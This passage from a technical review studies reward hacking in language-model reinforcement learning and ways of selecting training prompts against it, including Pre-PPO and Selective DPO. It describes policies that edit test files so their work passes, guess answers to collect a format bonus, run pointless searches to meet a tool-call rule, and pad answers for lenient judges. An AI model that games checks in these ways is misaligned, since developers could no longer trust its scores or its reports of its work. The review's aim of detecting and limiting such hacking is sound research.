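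*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) used the same puzzles but defined the hack rate as the average test reward minus the average true reward. This difference undercounts hacks when a policy solves some puzzles but accidentally breaks their test files. If 30 of 100 rollouts are hacks and another five are correct solutions with a broken test, the share of hacks is 30%, but the difference is only 25 percentage points. The difference is easier to calculate, though, because it doesn't require matching the two rewards for each rollout.

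Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on example solutions, a tenth of which were hacks, and then trained it on the test reward. The hack rate exceeded 96% without a KL penalty and at both penalty strengths they tried. They suggest that a hacked answer can share most of its wording with an honest one, in which case the penalty barely affects it.

Most coding prompts have no exact true reward. The usual substitute is to hide some tests from the policy, but a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may have a bug rather than be cheating. For ordinary programming problems, *Countdown-Code* therefore used another language model to look for specific signs of cheating, such as values copied from the visible tests. The model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was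 between 0.60 and 0.81). Telling bugs from cheating matters less for choosing prompts than for measuring hacking, because training reinforces a buggy program that passes weak tests just as strongly as one that takes a shortcut.

These checks require different amounts of work. Calculating the true reward for every rollout would be the most thorough, but a developer who could do that could train on the true reward directly. Auditing a fixed set of prompts before training only has to be done once. If every hack involves editing a file, as in the number puzzles, a program can detect hacks during training by comparing the files before and after each rollout.

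### Missing and wrong reference answers

Some faulty prompts can be found without a strong judge. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained an open model with 106 billion parameters through several stages of reinforcement learning, each with its own prompts. For the coding stage, Amazon removed every problem without tests, because no answer to such a problem could earn a reward.

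A wrong reference answer does more damage than a missing one. The verifier rejects correct solutions and rewards only those that repeat the mistake, so no rewarded correct solutions offset the false positives. To screen out such prompts, Chang and colleagues had a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, attempt each reasoning and coding problem, and kept only the problems where at least one attempt passed.

This screen cannot distinguish a faulty problem from one that is too hard for the strong model, so it also removes some good problems, especially when the model gets few attempts. For prompts with several formatting instructions, Chang and colleagues used a different strong model and gave it four attempts at each prompt. If that model can satisfy a prompt 20% of the time, it has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts, in which case the screen removes the prompt.

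The screen also doesn't catch tests that accept too much. A problem passes easily if its tests accept almost any program, or if the strong model itself hacked the reward. The screen finds scorers that are too strict or broken, so a prompt set also needs an audit, with extra tests or a stronger judge, to find scorers that are too lenient.

### Unclear tasks

When a prompt is ambiguous, the score depends on how the scorer interprets what the user wanted, and the policy can learn to satisfy that interpretation. Yao and colleagues found slightly more hacking on ambiguous prompts even with a better reward. Some unclear prompts contain contradictory instructions that no answer can satisfy, and these fail a solvability screen. Chang and colleagues removed long conversations for this reason when the strong model couldn't meet all the criteria in four attempts.

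A vague request such as "make this better" has the opposite problem, because a lenient judge may accept almost any answer to it. One inexpensive way to find such prompts is to have the judge grade the same answer several times and check whether the grades vary. The judge that scored Amazon's web-search tasks sometimes gave different grades to the same answer. Repeated grading reveals only random errors, though, and misses the persistent ones that Egashira and colleagues found more harmful.

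A clear prompt can still have a faulty rubric. When Chang and colleagues used about ten criteria per prompt, including some for desirable but optional content, the policy learnt to write long, repetitive answers that tried to cover them all. When they used only the necessary criteria, its final answers became shorter during training. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that rewarding answers for including content can make them longer and worse. In such cases, deleting the optional criteria is better than discarding the prompt.

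### Answer formats that reward guessing

Developers have many multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them easily, but the answers are also easy to guess. If the policy cannot solve a question with four options and picks one at random, an average of four rollouts in a group of 16 will be right, and the chance that at least one is right is 99%. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning preceded each lucky guess. True/false questions are worse, since half of all guesses earn the reward.

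Proof questions are hard to verify because the prompt already states the conclusion. A verifier has no final answer to compare with a reference, so it must judge every step of the argument. If it checks the steps only superficially, a policy can earn reward by writing something that resembles a proof and ends with the required statement. Programs can check proofs written in a formal language, but most proof questions ask for ordinary prose.

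A simple precaution, when the verifier checks only the final answer, is to exclude multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from training. Developers can keep some multiple-choice questions by removing the options and asking for the answer itself. This fails for questions such as "Which of the following is correct?", which make no sense without the options. The verifier must also recognise equivalent answers, such as two forms of the same algebraic expression. Otherwise, the rewrite replaces false positives with rejections of correct answers.

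### Answers that the model can guess

Questions in other formats can be guessable too. The answer to a long counting problem may be 0, 1 or 2, and the model may remember the answer to a well-known problem from its earlier training. To find such questions with a guess test, the developer instructs a model to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning, and removes the question if any of several attempts is correct.

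If each guess is correct with probability $p$ and the guesses are independent, a test with eight attempts removes a question with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

For a question with four options, the chance $p$ that the model guesses correctly is 0.25, and the test removes the question about 90% of the time. The test removes a question about 15% of the time when $p$ is 0.02, and about half the time when $p$ is about 0.08.

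The test works less well if the guesses are not independent. A model that chooses the same option in all eight attempts has effectively guessed once, so the removal rate for four-option questions falls to 25%. Sampling with more randomness reduces this problem.

The questions that pass the test are not necessarily safer. If a set contains 10,000 four-option questions that the model can only guess at, about 1,000 will pass by chance, and the policy can guess their answers as easily as those of the questions removed. Excluding all multiple-choice questions avoids this problem, and the guess test is more useful for finding guessable questions in the rest of the set.

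The test removes some harmless questions. A model that answers "What is 12 times 12?" without writing out any steps knows the answer, and rewarding it is not a mistake. Losing such questions does little harm to a set meant to teach reasoning, but the test would be a poor way to filter prompts meant to teach factual knowledge.

Chang and colleagues adapted the idea to questions that should require a web search. Because the prompts were meant to teach searching, they wanted to remove questions the policy could answer from memory. They let the policy attempt each question eight times with its search tools switched off, though it could still reason, and removed the question if any attempt was correct. This removed roughly a quarter of 36,614 questions.

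Filtering alone did not stop the guessing. An early version of the search reward included a bonus for giving a final answer in the right format, and the policy learnt to get it by guessing without searching. Chang and colleagues removed the bonus and gave a positive reward only if the policy made at least two successful tool calls. A policy that has memorised an answer can still run two pointless searches before giving it. They left this loophole open and monitored it by reading samples of the policy's work.

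### How long different scorers remain useful

A prompt that passes these filters can still have an unreliable scorer. In experiments at ByteDance, Shen and colleagues found that test scores rose throughout training for tasks checked by a program. For tasks scored by a judge with a correct reference answer, scores rose until about step 2,800. When the reference was only the best of several answers from an earlier version of the model, scores rose until about step 2,100 and then fell.

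These curves do not isolate the effect of the scorer, because each scorer handled different tasks. Programs checked code, for example, while the judge that was not given correct answers scored tasks such as creative writing, which might have stopped improving early under any scorer. Still, the order of the curves matches what one would expect from the number of exploitable errors, and the final decline suggests that a lack of room to improve was not the only cause.

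An average over all tasks can hide the decline. In ByteDance's initial run, the overall score did not peak until around step 3,500. A developer should plot test scores separately for each scorer and, when the scores for one scorer start to fall, stop training on its prompts or improve the scorer. Shen and colleagues responded by choosing prompts that scored low in a trial run and giving more of the prompt set to tasks that a program could check.

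### Choosing prompts that a reward model can score

Prompts whose answers are scored by a reward model need a separate filter because they usually have no reference answer. In the last stage of Amazon's training, the open reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored the policy's answers to general requests. Chang and colleagues took candidate prompts from three public preference datasets, which pair a preferred answer with a rejected one. They discarded examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate answers and scored the rest.

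| Dataset | Original examples | Valid examples | Mean score, preferred answer | Mean score, rejected answer | Mean length of preferred answer, tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

These are Bradley-Terry scores, so their levels are not comparable across datasets. The gap between preferred and rejected answers is more informative, and it was widest for HelpSteer3, at 6.65 points versus 4.18 for HH-RLHF. On this evidence, the reward model seemed most reliable on HelpSteer3.

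Training gave the opposite result. With HelpSteer3 prompts, the reward increased slowly while the policy became worse at scientific reasoning and instruction following. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not score answers to these broader, more complex prompts consistently. The dataset's fixed answers had been easier to tell apart than the policy's own answers, which are the ones the reward model scores during training. An audit should therefore use rollouts from the policy rather than accuracy on an existing preference dataset.

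The reward rose slowly during training on the HelpSteer3 prompts, which fits a noisy scorer better than the typical pattern of reward hacking, in which the reward climbs while quality falls. Training on these prompts made the policy worse whatever the cause, so the distinction hardly affects the choice of prompts.

Chang and colleagues also excluded prompts with complicated constraints or tool use because the reward model could not assess them reliably. They trained on the 75,815 valid prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of mostly short conversations about being helpful and avoiding harm. The validity filter was important, since an earlier run on the unfiltered set had noticeably damaged coding and instruction following. The final run used the dataset's prompts but not its answers, so the filter probably helped by removing broken or incomplete prompts.

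After this stage, the policy's win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark, and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Its scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that Chang and colleagues monitored during the run changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. The training also included a penalty for long answers. They published no scores for the HelpSteer3 run and no hack rates. The results show that the chosen prompts worked with this reward model, but not how much of the improvement came from choosing them.

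### The cost of filtering

These filters favour tasks with short, checkable answers. In Amazon's reasoning stage, 83.5% of the prompts asked for a final answer in a marked box, which the verifier compared with a reference typically five tokens long. A developer who removes every prompt without a dependable check removes essays, advice, stories and most proofs from training. Training will still change the policy's answers to such prompts, but the policy will not be rewarded for writing them well.

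Amazon's results are consistent with such a drawback but do not prove it. After six stages of reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, the policy won 38.6% of its creative-writing comparisons. GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had trained from the same base model, won 60.3%. The next stage, which used a reward model, closed most of the gap. Chang and colleagues reported no creative-writing score from before the six stages, so the policy may have been weak at creative writing from the start.

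Keeping some open-ended prompts with an imperfect scorer may therefore be better than removing them all. Amazon put these prompts in a short final stage and released the checkpoint from iteration 29, which gave the policy little time to exploit the reward model. The ByteDance curves also suggest that a weaker scorer can be useful for a limited number of steps.

Repairing the scorer, for example by adding tests to a coding problem or splitting a compound criterion, keeps the task in training and avoids losing coverage. Some repairs help more than others, as Li and colleagues found when they compared two patches to the same verifier. Removing the prompt makes more sense when nobody can say what a correct answer would look like, or when checking the answers would cost more than the prompt is worth.

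## Choosing prompts that score low in a trial run: the Pre-PPO method

Auditing millions of prompts with a stricter check requires a lot of resources. Shen and colleagues at ByteDance used the training reward instead, which requires fewer. Their method, Pre-PPO, scores the policy's answers to a large pool of new prompts and keeps only the prompts with the lowest scores. They had noticed that very high scores from their judge often came from reward hacking.

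### Five million new prompts and no improvement

ByteDance researchers began with one million prompts from public sources and human annotators, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following, creative writing and other tasks. They then collected about five million more, mainly from open sources, and trained a model of about 25 billion parameters on all of them. It scored 37.7 on their main test set, the same as a model trained on the original million. Coding scores rose slightly, from 50.9 to 51.6, but scores on tasks unlike those in training fell from 40.5 to 39.0.

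Shen and colleagues give the number of added prompts as five million in their main text but six million in a figure caption and an appendix. The caption counts the original million separately, so six million is probably not the total of old and new prompts. The method selects a tenth of the new prompts in either case, which is 500,000 or 600,000.

To find out why the new prompts had not helped, the researchers looked at the scores from their generative judge. A score of 0.5 means the judge rated the policy's answer equal to the reference answer, and about 90% of the new prompts scored higher than that.

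This was implausible, because it is hard to improve on a correct solution or on the best of several answers from the model before RL training. Shen and colleagues mention that RLHF only brought their model to about the level of the best of five such answers. If the policy and the reference were about equally good, roughly half the scores should have been above 0.5.

The researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many were hacks and were worse than the references. Hacks were more frequent and more severe at higher scores. The researchers did not publish how many answers they read or what share they judged to be hacks, so the strength of this relationship is unknown.

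### How the selection works

Pre-PPO has five steps:

1. Train the policy with PPO on the original and new prompts together, as a trial run.
2. Score the policy's answers to the new prompts with the judge.
3. Normalise the scores within each domain, such as mathematics or creative writing.
4. Keep the 10% of new prompts with the lowest normalised scores.
5. Add these to the original million prompts and train again with PPO.

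All the original prompts stay in the set, whatever their scores. The researchers made the selection using only the 25-billion-parameter model, and reused that selection for a model of about 150 billion parameters to save computation.

The third step is there because the judge's scores have different distributions in different domains. Shen and colleagues do not give their formula, but a common choice is

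$$z=\frac{s-\mu_d}{\sigma_d},$$

where $s$ is the prompt's score, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in its domain. Suppose there are ten new prompts, five in each of two domains, and the developer wants to keep two.

| Domain | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Mathematics | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 |
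| Stories | 0.72, 0.80, 0.82, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.04 | −1.93, 0, 0.48, 0.72, 0.72 |

Normalisation stops the selection from consisting mostly of prompts from whichever domain the judge scores lowest. Without it, the developer would keep the mathematics prompts that scored 0.30 and 0.40, and no story prompts. With it, the developer keeps the mathematics prompt that scored 0.30 and the story prompt that scored 0.72.

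The drawback is that 0.72 is still far above parity. If the policy has learnt a habit that raises its score on every story, normalisation subtracts the part of the increase that all the stories share, and the developer keeps the story prompt with the least inflated score, although that score is still inflated. In ByteDance's pool, the lowest tenth by raw score would have been almost exactly the prompts on which the policy did no better than the reference. After normalisation, the lowest tenth may also include prompts on which the policy did better.

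The formula also affects which prompts are kept. If the developer subtracted the domain mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the lowest story prompt would score −0.08 and the two lowest mathematics prompts would score −0.20 and −0.10, so the developer would keep the same two mathematics prompts as with raw scores. Ranking the prompts within each domain and keeping the lowest fifth of each would guarantee one prompt from each domain.

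### Results for the combined method

Most of the published results combine Pre-PPO with a second change, training on coding and mathematics prompts before introducing the other domains. The baseline used only the original million prompts.

| Model | Test set | Baseline | Combined method | Difference |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 billion parameters | V1.0 | 37.7 | 38.8 | +1.1 |
| 25 billion parameters | V2.0 | 23.9 | 25.1 | +1.2 |
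| 150 billion parameters | V1.0 | 49.7 | 50.8 | +1.1 |
| 150 billion parameters | V2.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 | +1.4 |

The researchers tested each model on V1.0 every 100 steps, up to step 4,000, and chose the checkpoint with the highest score. Picking the best of about 40 checkpoints tends to inflate both methods' V1.0 scores. The harder V2.0 set gives a cleaner comparison because the researchers didn't use it to choose checkpoints, although it shares some prompts with V1.0.

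The largest gain in any one skill was in science and mathematics, where the larger model's score rose from 28.0 to 31.9 on V2.0. But results for single skills were not very stable. On natural language processing tasks, the larger model's score fell by 0.8 points on V1.0 but rose by nearly three on V2.0. Shen and colleagues mark some differences as statistically significant but do not report repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary by chance.

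Human evaluators also preferred the combined method, giving the larger model an average of 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the baseline (p = 0.01). This is stronger evidence than a higher score from the judge, because the policy had not trained on these people's ratings. The ratings rose in all five categories, but only the rise in science and mathematics was statistically significant on its own (76.7 to 80.6, p = 0.04). In creative writing, where the judge had no correct solutions to compare with, the rise from 52.1 to 54.6 could more easily have been chance (p = 0.09). The evaluators also noticed more problems with how code was displayed.

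### Results for Pre-PPO alone

Shen and colleagues also trained the larger model with Pre-PPO alone. Its score on V2.0 rose from 34.0 to 35.1, and training on coding and mathematics before other tasks added another 0.3 points. Pre-PPO therefore seems to account for most of the combined gain on this test set. The human evaluation covered only the combined method, so Pre-PPO's separate effect on the evaluators' ratings is unknown.

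With Pre-PPO alone, the larger model improved most on tasks unlike those in training (35.0 to 37.9), while instruction following fell slightly (36.3 to 35.9). Some of the differences in this table are wrong. For example, the knowledge score rose from 45.6 to 45.7, but the table lists an improvement of 1.1. The overall difference is correct.

On the smaller model, Pre-PPO performed about as well as the baseline for about 2,000 steps. The baseline then levelled off, while the Pre-PPO model continued to improve until step 4,000. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the selected prompts are harder to hack. But the baseline had no new prompts, so its early plateau does not show how low-scoring new prompts compare with high-scoring ones. The low-scoring prompts may also have left the policy more to learn, since training on prompts it already answers well can do little good even when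 the judge is accurate.

### Keeping more of the new prompts

The researchers then tried keeping the lowest-scoring 20% and 50% of the new prompts instead of the lowest 10%. Overall performance fell noticeably in both cases. They concluded that good training prompts are scarce and that collecting more prompts does not necessarily help.

Keeping more new prompts also changed the mixture, as the following figures show for the smaller model. They assume five million new prompts.

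| Share of new prompts kept | New prompts | Original prompts as a share of the set | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% | 37.7 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 67% | Better than baseline late in training |
| 20% | 1,000,000 | 50% | Worse than with 10% |
| 50% | 2,500,000 | 29% | Worse than with 10% |
| 100% | 5,000,000 | 17% | 37.7 |

Going from 10% to 50% adds prompts with higher scores, but it also reduces the original prompts' share of the set from two-thirds to less than a third. If the original prompts were better than the new ones, performance could fall for that reason alone. This matters especially if training ends before the policy has seen the whole set. For example, 4,000 steps with 256 prompts each would use about a million prompts, so adding more would change the mixture but not the amount of training.

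The table gives some evidence that selecting low-scoring prompts helps. The model scored the same with none of the new prompts as with all of them, so a random tenth would probably make little difference, yet the lowest-scoring tenth improved the score. However, adding some of the new prompts could work better than adding none or all of them even without selection, if a few add useful variety and a large number crowd out better prompts.

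### Edit distance between answers

Shen and colleagues did not think that less hacking on judge-scored tasks could fully explain their results, because the combined method also did better than the trial run on mathematics and coding, with roughly the same number of prompts for those tasks. They suspected that the policy was learning from finer differences between answers.

To test this idea, they sampled five answers to each prompt and measured the edit distance between them, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The distance between "x = 3" and "x = 8" is one character edit, while two stories about a lighthouse might be thousands of edits apart. They took the largest distance between any two answers to each prompt, sorted the prompts into bins by this distance, and calculated the average normalised score in each bin.

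The prompts that Pre-PPO discarded in mathematics and logic tended to have answers that differed only slightly, while those it discarded in creative writing and role-play tended to have answers that differed greatly. The small differences in mathematics and logic could be because a policy that finds a problem easy writes nearly the same correct solution each time.

The scorers also differed in how well they separated similar answers. The verifiers gave clearly different scores to answers only a few edits apart. The judge did too when it had a correct solution, though to a lesser extent. Without one, it gave such answers almost the same score and separated only answers that were very different. A policy trained with this judge would therefore learn mostly from large differences. Shen and colleagues suggest that learning these first makes the policy's answers less varied and leaves it less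 able to learn finer distinctions later.

This explanation does not fit well with the selection rule. Shen and colleagues describe the selected prompts as rich in fine differences between answers, but in mathematics and logic Pre-PPO had discarded the prompts with the finest differences. When they restored these prompts, overall performance improved slightly. They do not say by how much, but the improvement suggests that selecting low-scoring prompts did not help in mathematics and logic, and that the benefit came from removing high-scoring creative prompts. They draw a similar conclusion, blaming the large differences the policy learnt from creative writing and role-play.

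The same result is some evidence against the view that hard prompts are what matters, because adding back the mathematics prompts on which the policy had scored relatively well did no harm. When the judge has a correct solution to compare with, a high score often means that the answer is correct, whereas a high score on a story may mean that the policy has learnt the judge's tastes.

Shen and colleagues call edit distance a rough measure that takes a lot of computation, and they have not trained a model on prompts sorted by it. They also say that prompts with large differences are useful later in training. The measure would be less informative for models that write long chains of reasoning, because two chains can differ in thousands of places and still reach the same answer.

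The combined method kept answers to creative and role-play prompts more varied than the baseline did, while answers to mathematics and coding prompts became less varied. The creative answers may have stayed varied because the policy picked up fewer stock phrases that the judge scores highly. But variety usually declines during training, so another possible explanation is that the policy was learning less from creative prompts.

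### Whether difficulty protects a prompt from hacking

The NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper describes the selected prompts as "inherently challenging and thus less prone to reward hacking". Here Shen and colleagues claim that difficulty reduces hacking, which is different from their observation that high scores often went with hacking.

Suppose that a prompt's score has three parts:

$$s=q+h+e.$$

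Here $q$ is the true quality of the policy's answer relative to the reference, $h$ is the extra credit it gets by exploiting the judge, and $e$ is random error. Prompts with a low $s$ tend to have low values of all three. The selected prompts will look harder, because $q$ is low, and less hacked, because $h$ is low, even if difficulty has no effect on hacking.

Suppose, for example, that the three parts are independent and normally distributed, and that $q$ and $h$ each account for a quarter of the variance in scores. The lowest tenth of scores then averages about 1.75 standard deviations below the mean. Among those prompts, $q$ and $h$ each average about 0.88 of their own standard deviations below their means. Selecting these prompts would reduce hacking quite effectively, but choosing prompts for their difficulty instead would give no protection.

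Difficulty and hacking are probably related, but not always in the way that Shen and colleagues suggest. A hard prompt produces few correct answers, so a hack can receive most of the positive reinforcement. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks that come with tests, and found that false positives were common at every level of difficulty, which is also evidence against a general rule linking difficulty to hacking.

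How much a low score protects against hacking also depends on when the developer measures it. If the answers come from a late checkpoint of the trial run, the policy has had thousands of steps to find a hack, and a low score suggests that it hasn't found one for that prompt. This is probably the best argument for Pre-PPO. If the answers come from an early checkpoint, a low score may only mean that the policy had not learnt the task yet. Shen and colleagues do not specify the checkpoint. Even a low score from a late checkpoint doesn't guarantee that the policy won't hack the prompt later, because the second run trains on a different mixture and may lead the policy to different hacks.

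### Other reasons for a low score

Some low-scoring prompts have a faulty reference or test. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found that a SWE-Gym task the model never solved was more likely than not to have a test that rejected correct fixes. On 20 flawed tasks where the researchers could switch off every suspect check, 30% of the answers that had earned no reward then passed. A method that selects low-scoring prompts would tend to pick such tasks.

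Selecting low-scoring prompts can greatly increase the share of faulty ones. Suppose that 2% of five million new prompts have a wrong reference answer, and that all of these score in the lowest tenth. The 500,000 selected prompts would then include 100,000 faulty ones, raising their share from 2% to 20%. After the developer adds the original million prompts, faulty new prompts would still make up nearly 7% of the training set. The gains at ByteDance suggest that such prompts did no serious damage there, possibly because the policy learns very little from a prompt when every answer gets the same low score.

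The method can also select unanswerable prompts. If a user asks for a summary of a document but has not attached it, the policy's answer and the reference may be equally useless, so the judge should give a score of about 0.5. That would be an average score in most collections, but about 90% of the prompts in ByteDance's pool scored higher, so it would be near the lowest tenth before normalisation.

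Poor wording can lower scores on otherwise easy tasks. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a paper on training with pairs of better and worse answers, argues that an instruction's quality affects the whole range of answers a model gives, including the worst ones. When a judge compares the policy's answer with a reference answer, this effect may partly cancel out, because the model that wrote the reference worked from the same instruction. But the reference was the best of several attempts, so if an unclear instruction produces very uneven answers, the policy's answer will usually be worse than the reference.

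The reference may also be unusually good because one of the model's several attempts happened to turn out well. The prompt then scores low even though it is no harder than similar ones. A prompt can also score low because the judge marks down good answers to it.

### The missing comparison

Shen and colleagues do not report a run with a random 10% of the new prompts, which would show whether the low scores mattered or whether any small addition would have helped. They also do not report a hack rate for the second run. The evidence that Pre-PPO reduced hacking is therefore higher test scores and a longer period of improvement, both of which could have other causes.

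Two other studies made the comparison with random selection and got different results. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) considered 24 prompts at each step and trained on the eight whose predicted success rate was closest to one half. This improved two of the six models tested. On one of those two, choosing eight of the 24 at random did no better than ordinary GRPO (difference 0.008, interval −0.003 to 0.019, over 18 random seeds). The improvement therefore came from the choice of prompts.

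*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a similar kind of selection in fine-tuning, a stage in which the model imitates written answers. The paper ranked 62,562 examples by the structure of their reasoning and predicted that training on the top 15,607 would beat a random sample of the same size by more than two percentage points. The selected examples gave an average score of 69.5 and the random ones 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The full set also gave 69.5. Earlier comparisons, which had seemed to favor smaller sets, used sets from different versions of the data. ByteDance's comparison involves reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning, but it has a similar weakness, because its original and new prompts came from different collections.

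If a random tenth of ByteDance's new prompts had done as well as the lowest-scoring tenth, the gain would have come from adding a modest number of new prompts. If the low-scoring prompts had done better than the random ones but led to just as many hacks, they would have been more useful for training but no safer. Only a lower hack rate with the low-scoring prompts than with the random ones would support the claim that Pre-PPO limits hacking.

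An outside team would find it difficult to run this experiment on the same data. The Hugging Face page for the paper by Shen and colleagues has no linked models or datasets, so the team would have to supply its own prompts and its own judge. It is also unclear whether the result extends to other training methods, since removing the hardest examples helped in experiments with DPO.

### Applying the method

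The case for Pre-PPO is strongest for prompts with no known correct answer, such as stories and role-play. A score far above the reference is suspicious on these prompts, and removing the ones that score that high probably accounts for much of the gain at ByteDance. A high score is more likely to be deserved on mathematics prompts with reliable solutions, and the experiment with restored prompts suggests keeping at least some of the high-scoring ones.

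A developer should check the selected prompts for faults before training on them. Ranking the pool first leaves fewer prompts to check. From a pool of five million, the developer could take the lowest-scoring million, have a strong model attempt those that have a reference solution or tests, and discard the ones it never solves. Prompts with neither need a different check, such as reading a sample from each domain to see how many are unclear or unanswerable.

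The developer should also read some of the high-scoring answers, as ByteDance's researchers did. If most are good, the judge is probably working and the filter would discard useful prompts. If most are hacks, the developer can see which habits the judge scores too highly and improve it before the second run.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a trial run, which at ByteDance meant training on six million prompts and then discarding most of the new ones. Using a smaller model for the trial takes less compute, and the prompts selected with the 25-billion-parameter model did help the larger one. But a larger model may find hacks that a smaller one misses, so it is worth scoring a sample of the selected prompts again during the larger model's training.

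## What makes an example hard, and when hard examples do harm

ByteDance's Pre-PPO method kept the prompts on which the policy scored lowest, and its results improved. Several other teams improved their models by removing the hardest examples. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers measure difficulty in at least five ways, some of which describe a prompt and others a pair of answers to it.

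| Sign of difficulty | Describes | Computed from | Cost | What else can make an example look hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low trial-run reward | Prompt | Average score of the policy's rollouts | Several scored rollouts per prompt, and in Pre-PPO a training run first | A harsh scorer, a faulty or unusually good reference answer, an unclear prompt |
| Low success rate | Prompt | Share of rollouts that a verifier accepts | Several checked rollouts per prompt | A wrong reference answer, tests that reject correct solutions |
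| Small reward gap | Pair | Score of the preferred answer minus score of the rejected one | Nothing if the dataset includes ratings, otherwise scoring both answers | Two equally good answers, noisy ratings |
| High validation loss | Pair | Loss of a model that did not train on the pair | Training extra models (six in the main study) | A wrong label, a preferred answer in an unusual style |
| Late learned step | Pair | Training step after which a model reliably favours the preferred answer | Testing held-out pairs after every update | The same as for validation loss |

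A hard prompt can have a pair of answers that is easy to rank. If the prompt is a difficult integral and the answers are a correct solution and a page of nonsense, almost any model can learn which is better. The prompt "What is the capital of France?" is easy, but two correct, polite answers to it are hard to rank.

### The DPO loss

The case for removing hard examples comes mostly from experiments with DPO, which trains on stored pairs. DPO starts from the formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

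$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $\beta$ is the penalty strength (written $\eta$ above) and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The first term is the implicit reward. In the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two answers matters, so $Z(x)$ cancels and leaves the implicit reward gap

$$m=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

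The DPO loss for the pair is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m).$$

Before training, the policy equals the starting model, so $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if $m$ rises to 2, and rises to 2.13 if $m$ falls to −2. The gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.12 when $m$ is 2 and 0.88 when $m$ is −2, so DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

DPO can reduce this loss while making both answers less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 1 and that of the rejected answer falls by 5, the gap still widens. Researchers call this fall in both probabilities likelihood displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) connects it with pairs whose answers are nearly alike.

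With a fixed dataset, the policy has no scorer to exploit during training, so it cannot discover new hacks. It can still learn the raters' biases, such as a preference for long answers.

### Selective DPO

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that overly difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity and make it worse. (This is a different Gao from the one who studied overoptimization.) They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They trained four models ten times each on different subsets of the data, and recorded when each run learnt to rank 300 held-out pairs. The learned step is

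$$\mathrm{LS}=\min\{t_0 : m_t>\delta \text{ for all } t>t_0\},$$

where $m_t$ is the implicit reward gap at step $t$ and $\delta$ is 0.4. The models learnt the pairs in a similar order in every run.

Finding the learned step means testing every pair after every update, so Gao and colleagues replaced it with a cheaper measure, the validation loss:

$$\mathrm{VL}=-\log\sigma(\hat m).$$

Here $\hat m$ is the pair's implicit reward gap under a model that trained on other pairs, because a model that had trained on the pair might have memorised it. For each of the four models, the rank correlation between average learned step and average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93.

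Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a DPO model on each.
2. Use each model to calculate the loss on the half it did not train on.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six models in total, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss.
5. Train the original model on these pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

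Since each of the six models trains on half the data, the preparation takes about as much training as three ordinary runs.

The main test used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 prompts with answers rated by GPT-4. Gao and colleagues compared the trained models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge model decides whether an answer beats one from a version of GPT-4.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate |
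|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 12.5% | 15.1% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 15.5% | 18.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 25.3% | 24.9% | 24.1% |

Gao and colleagues describe the gain as 9–16%, meaning percentage points in the first column of results. Adjusted for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers and attribute this to a possible bias in the data. They took the DPO figures from another team's paper, so the table does not come from a single controlled experiment.

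In a second, cleaner comparison, Gao and colleagues trained four models on two datasets, using all the pairs in random order (ordinary DPO), all the pairs sorted from easy to hard, or only the easy pairs in random order. They tuned the learning rate for ordinary DPO and reused it in the other conditions, which should have favoured ordinary DPO. The easy pairs gave better results for every model and dataset, and on UltraFeedback the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4 points overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

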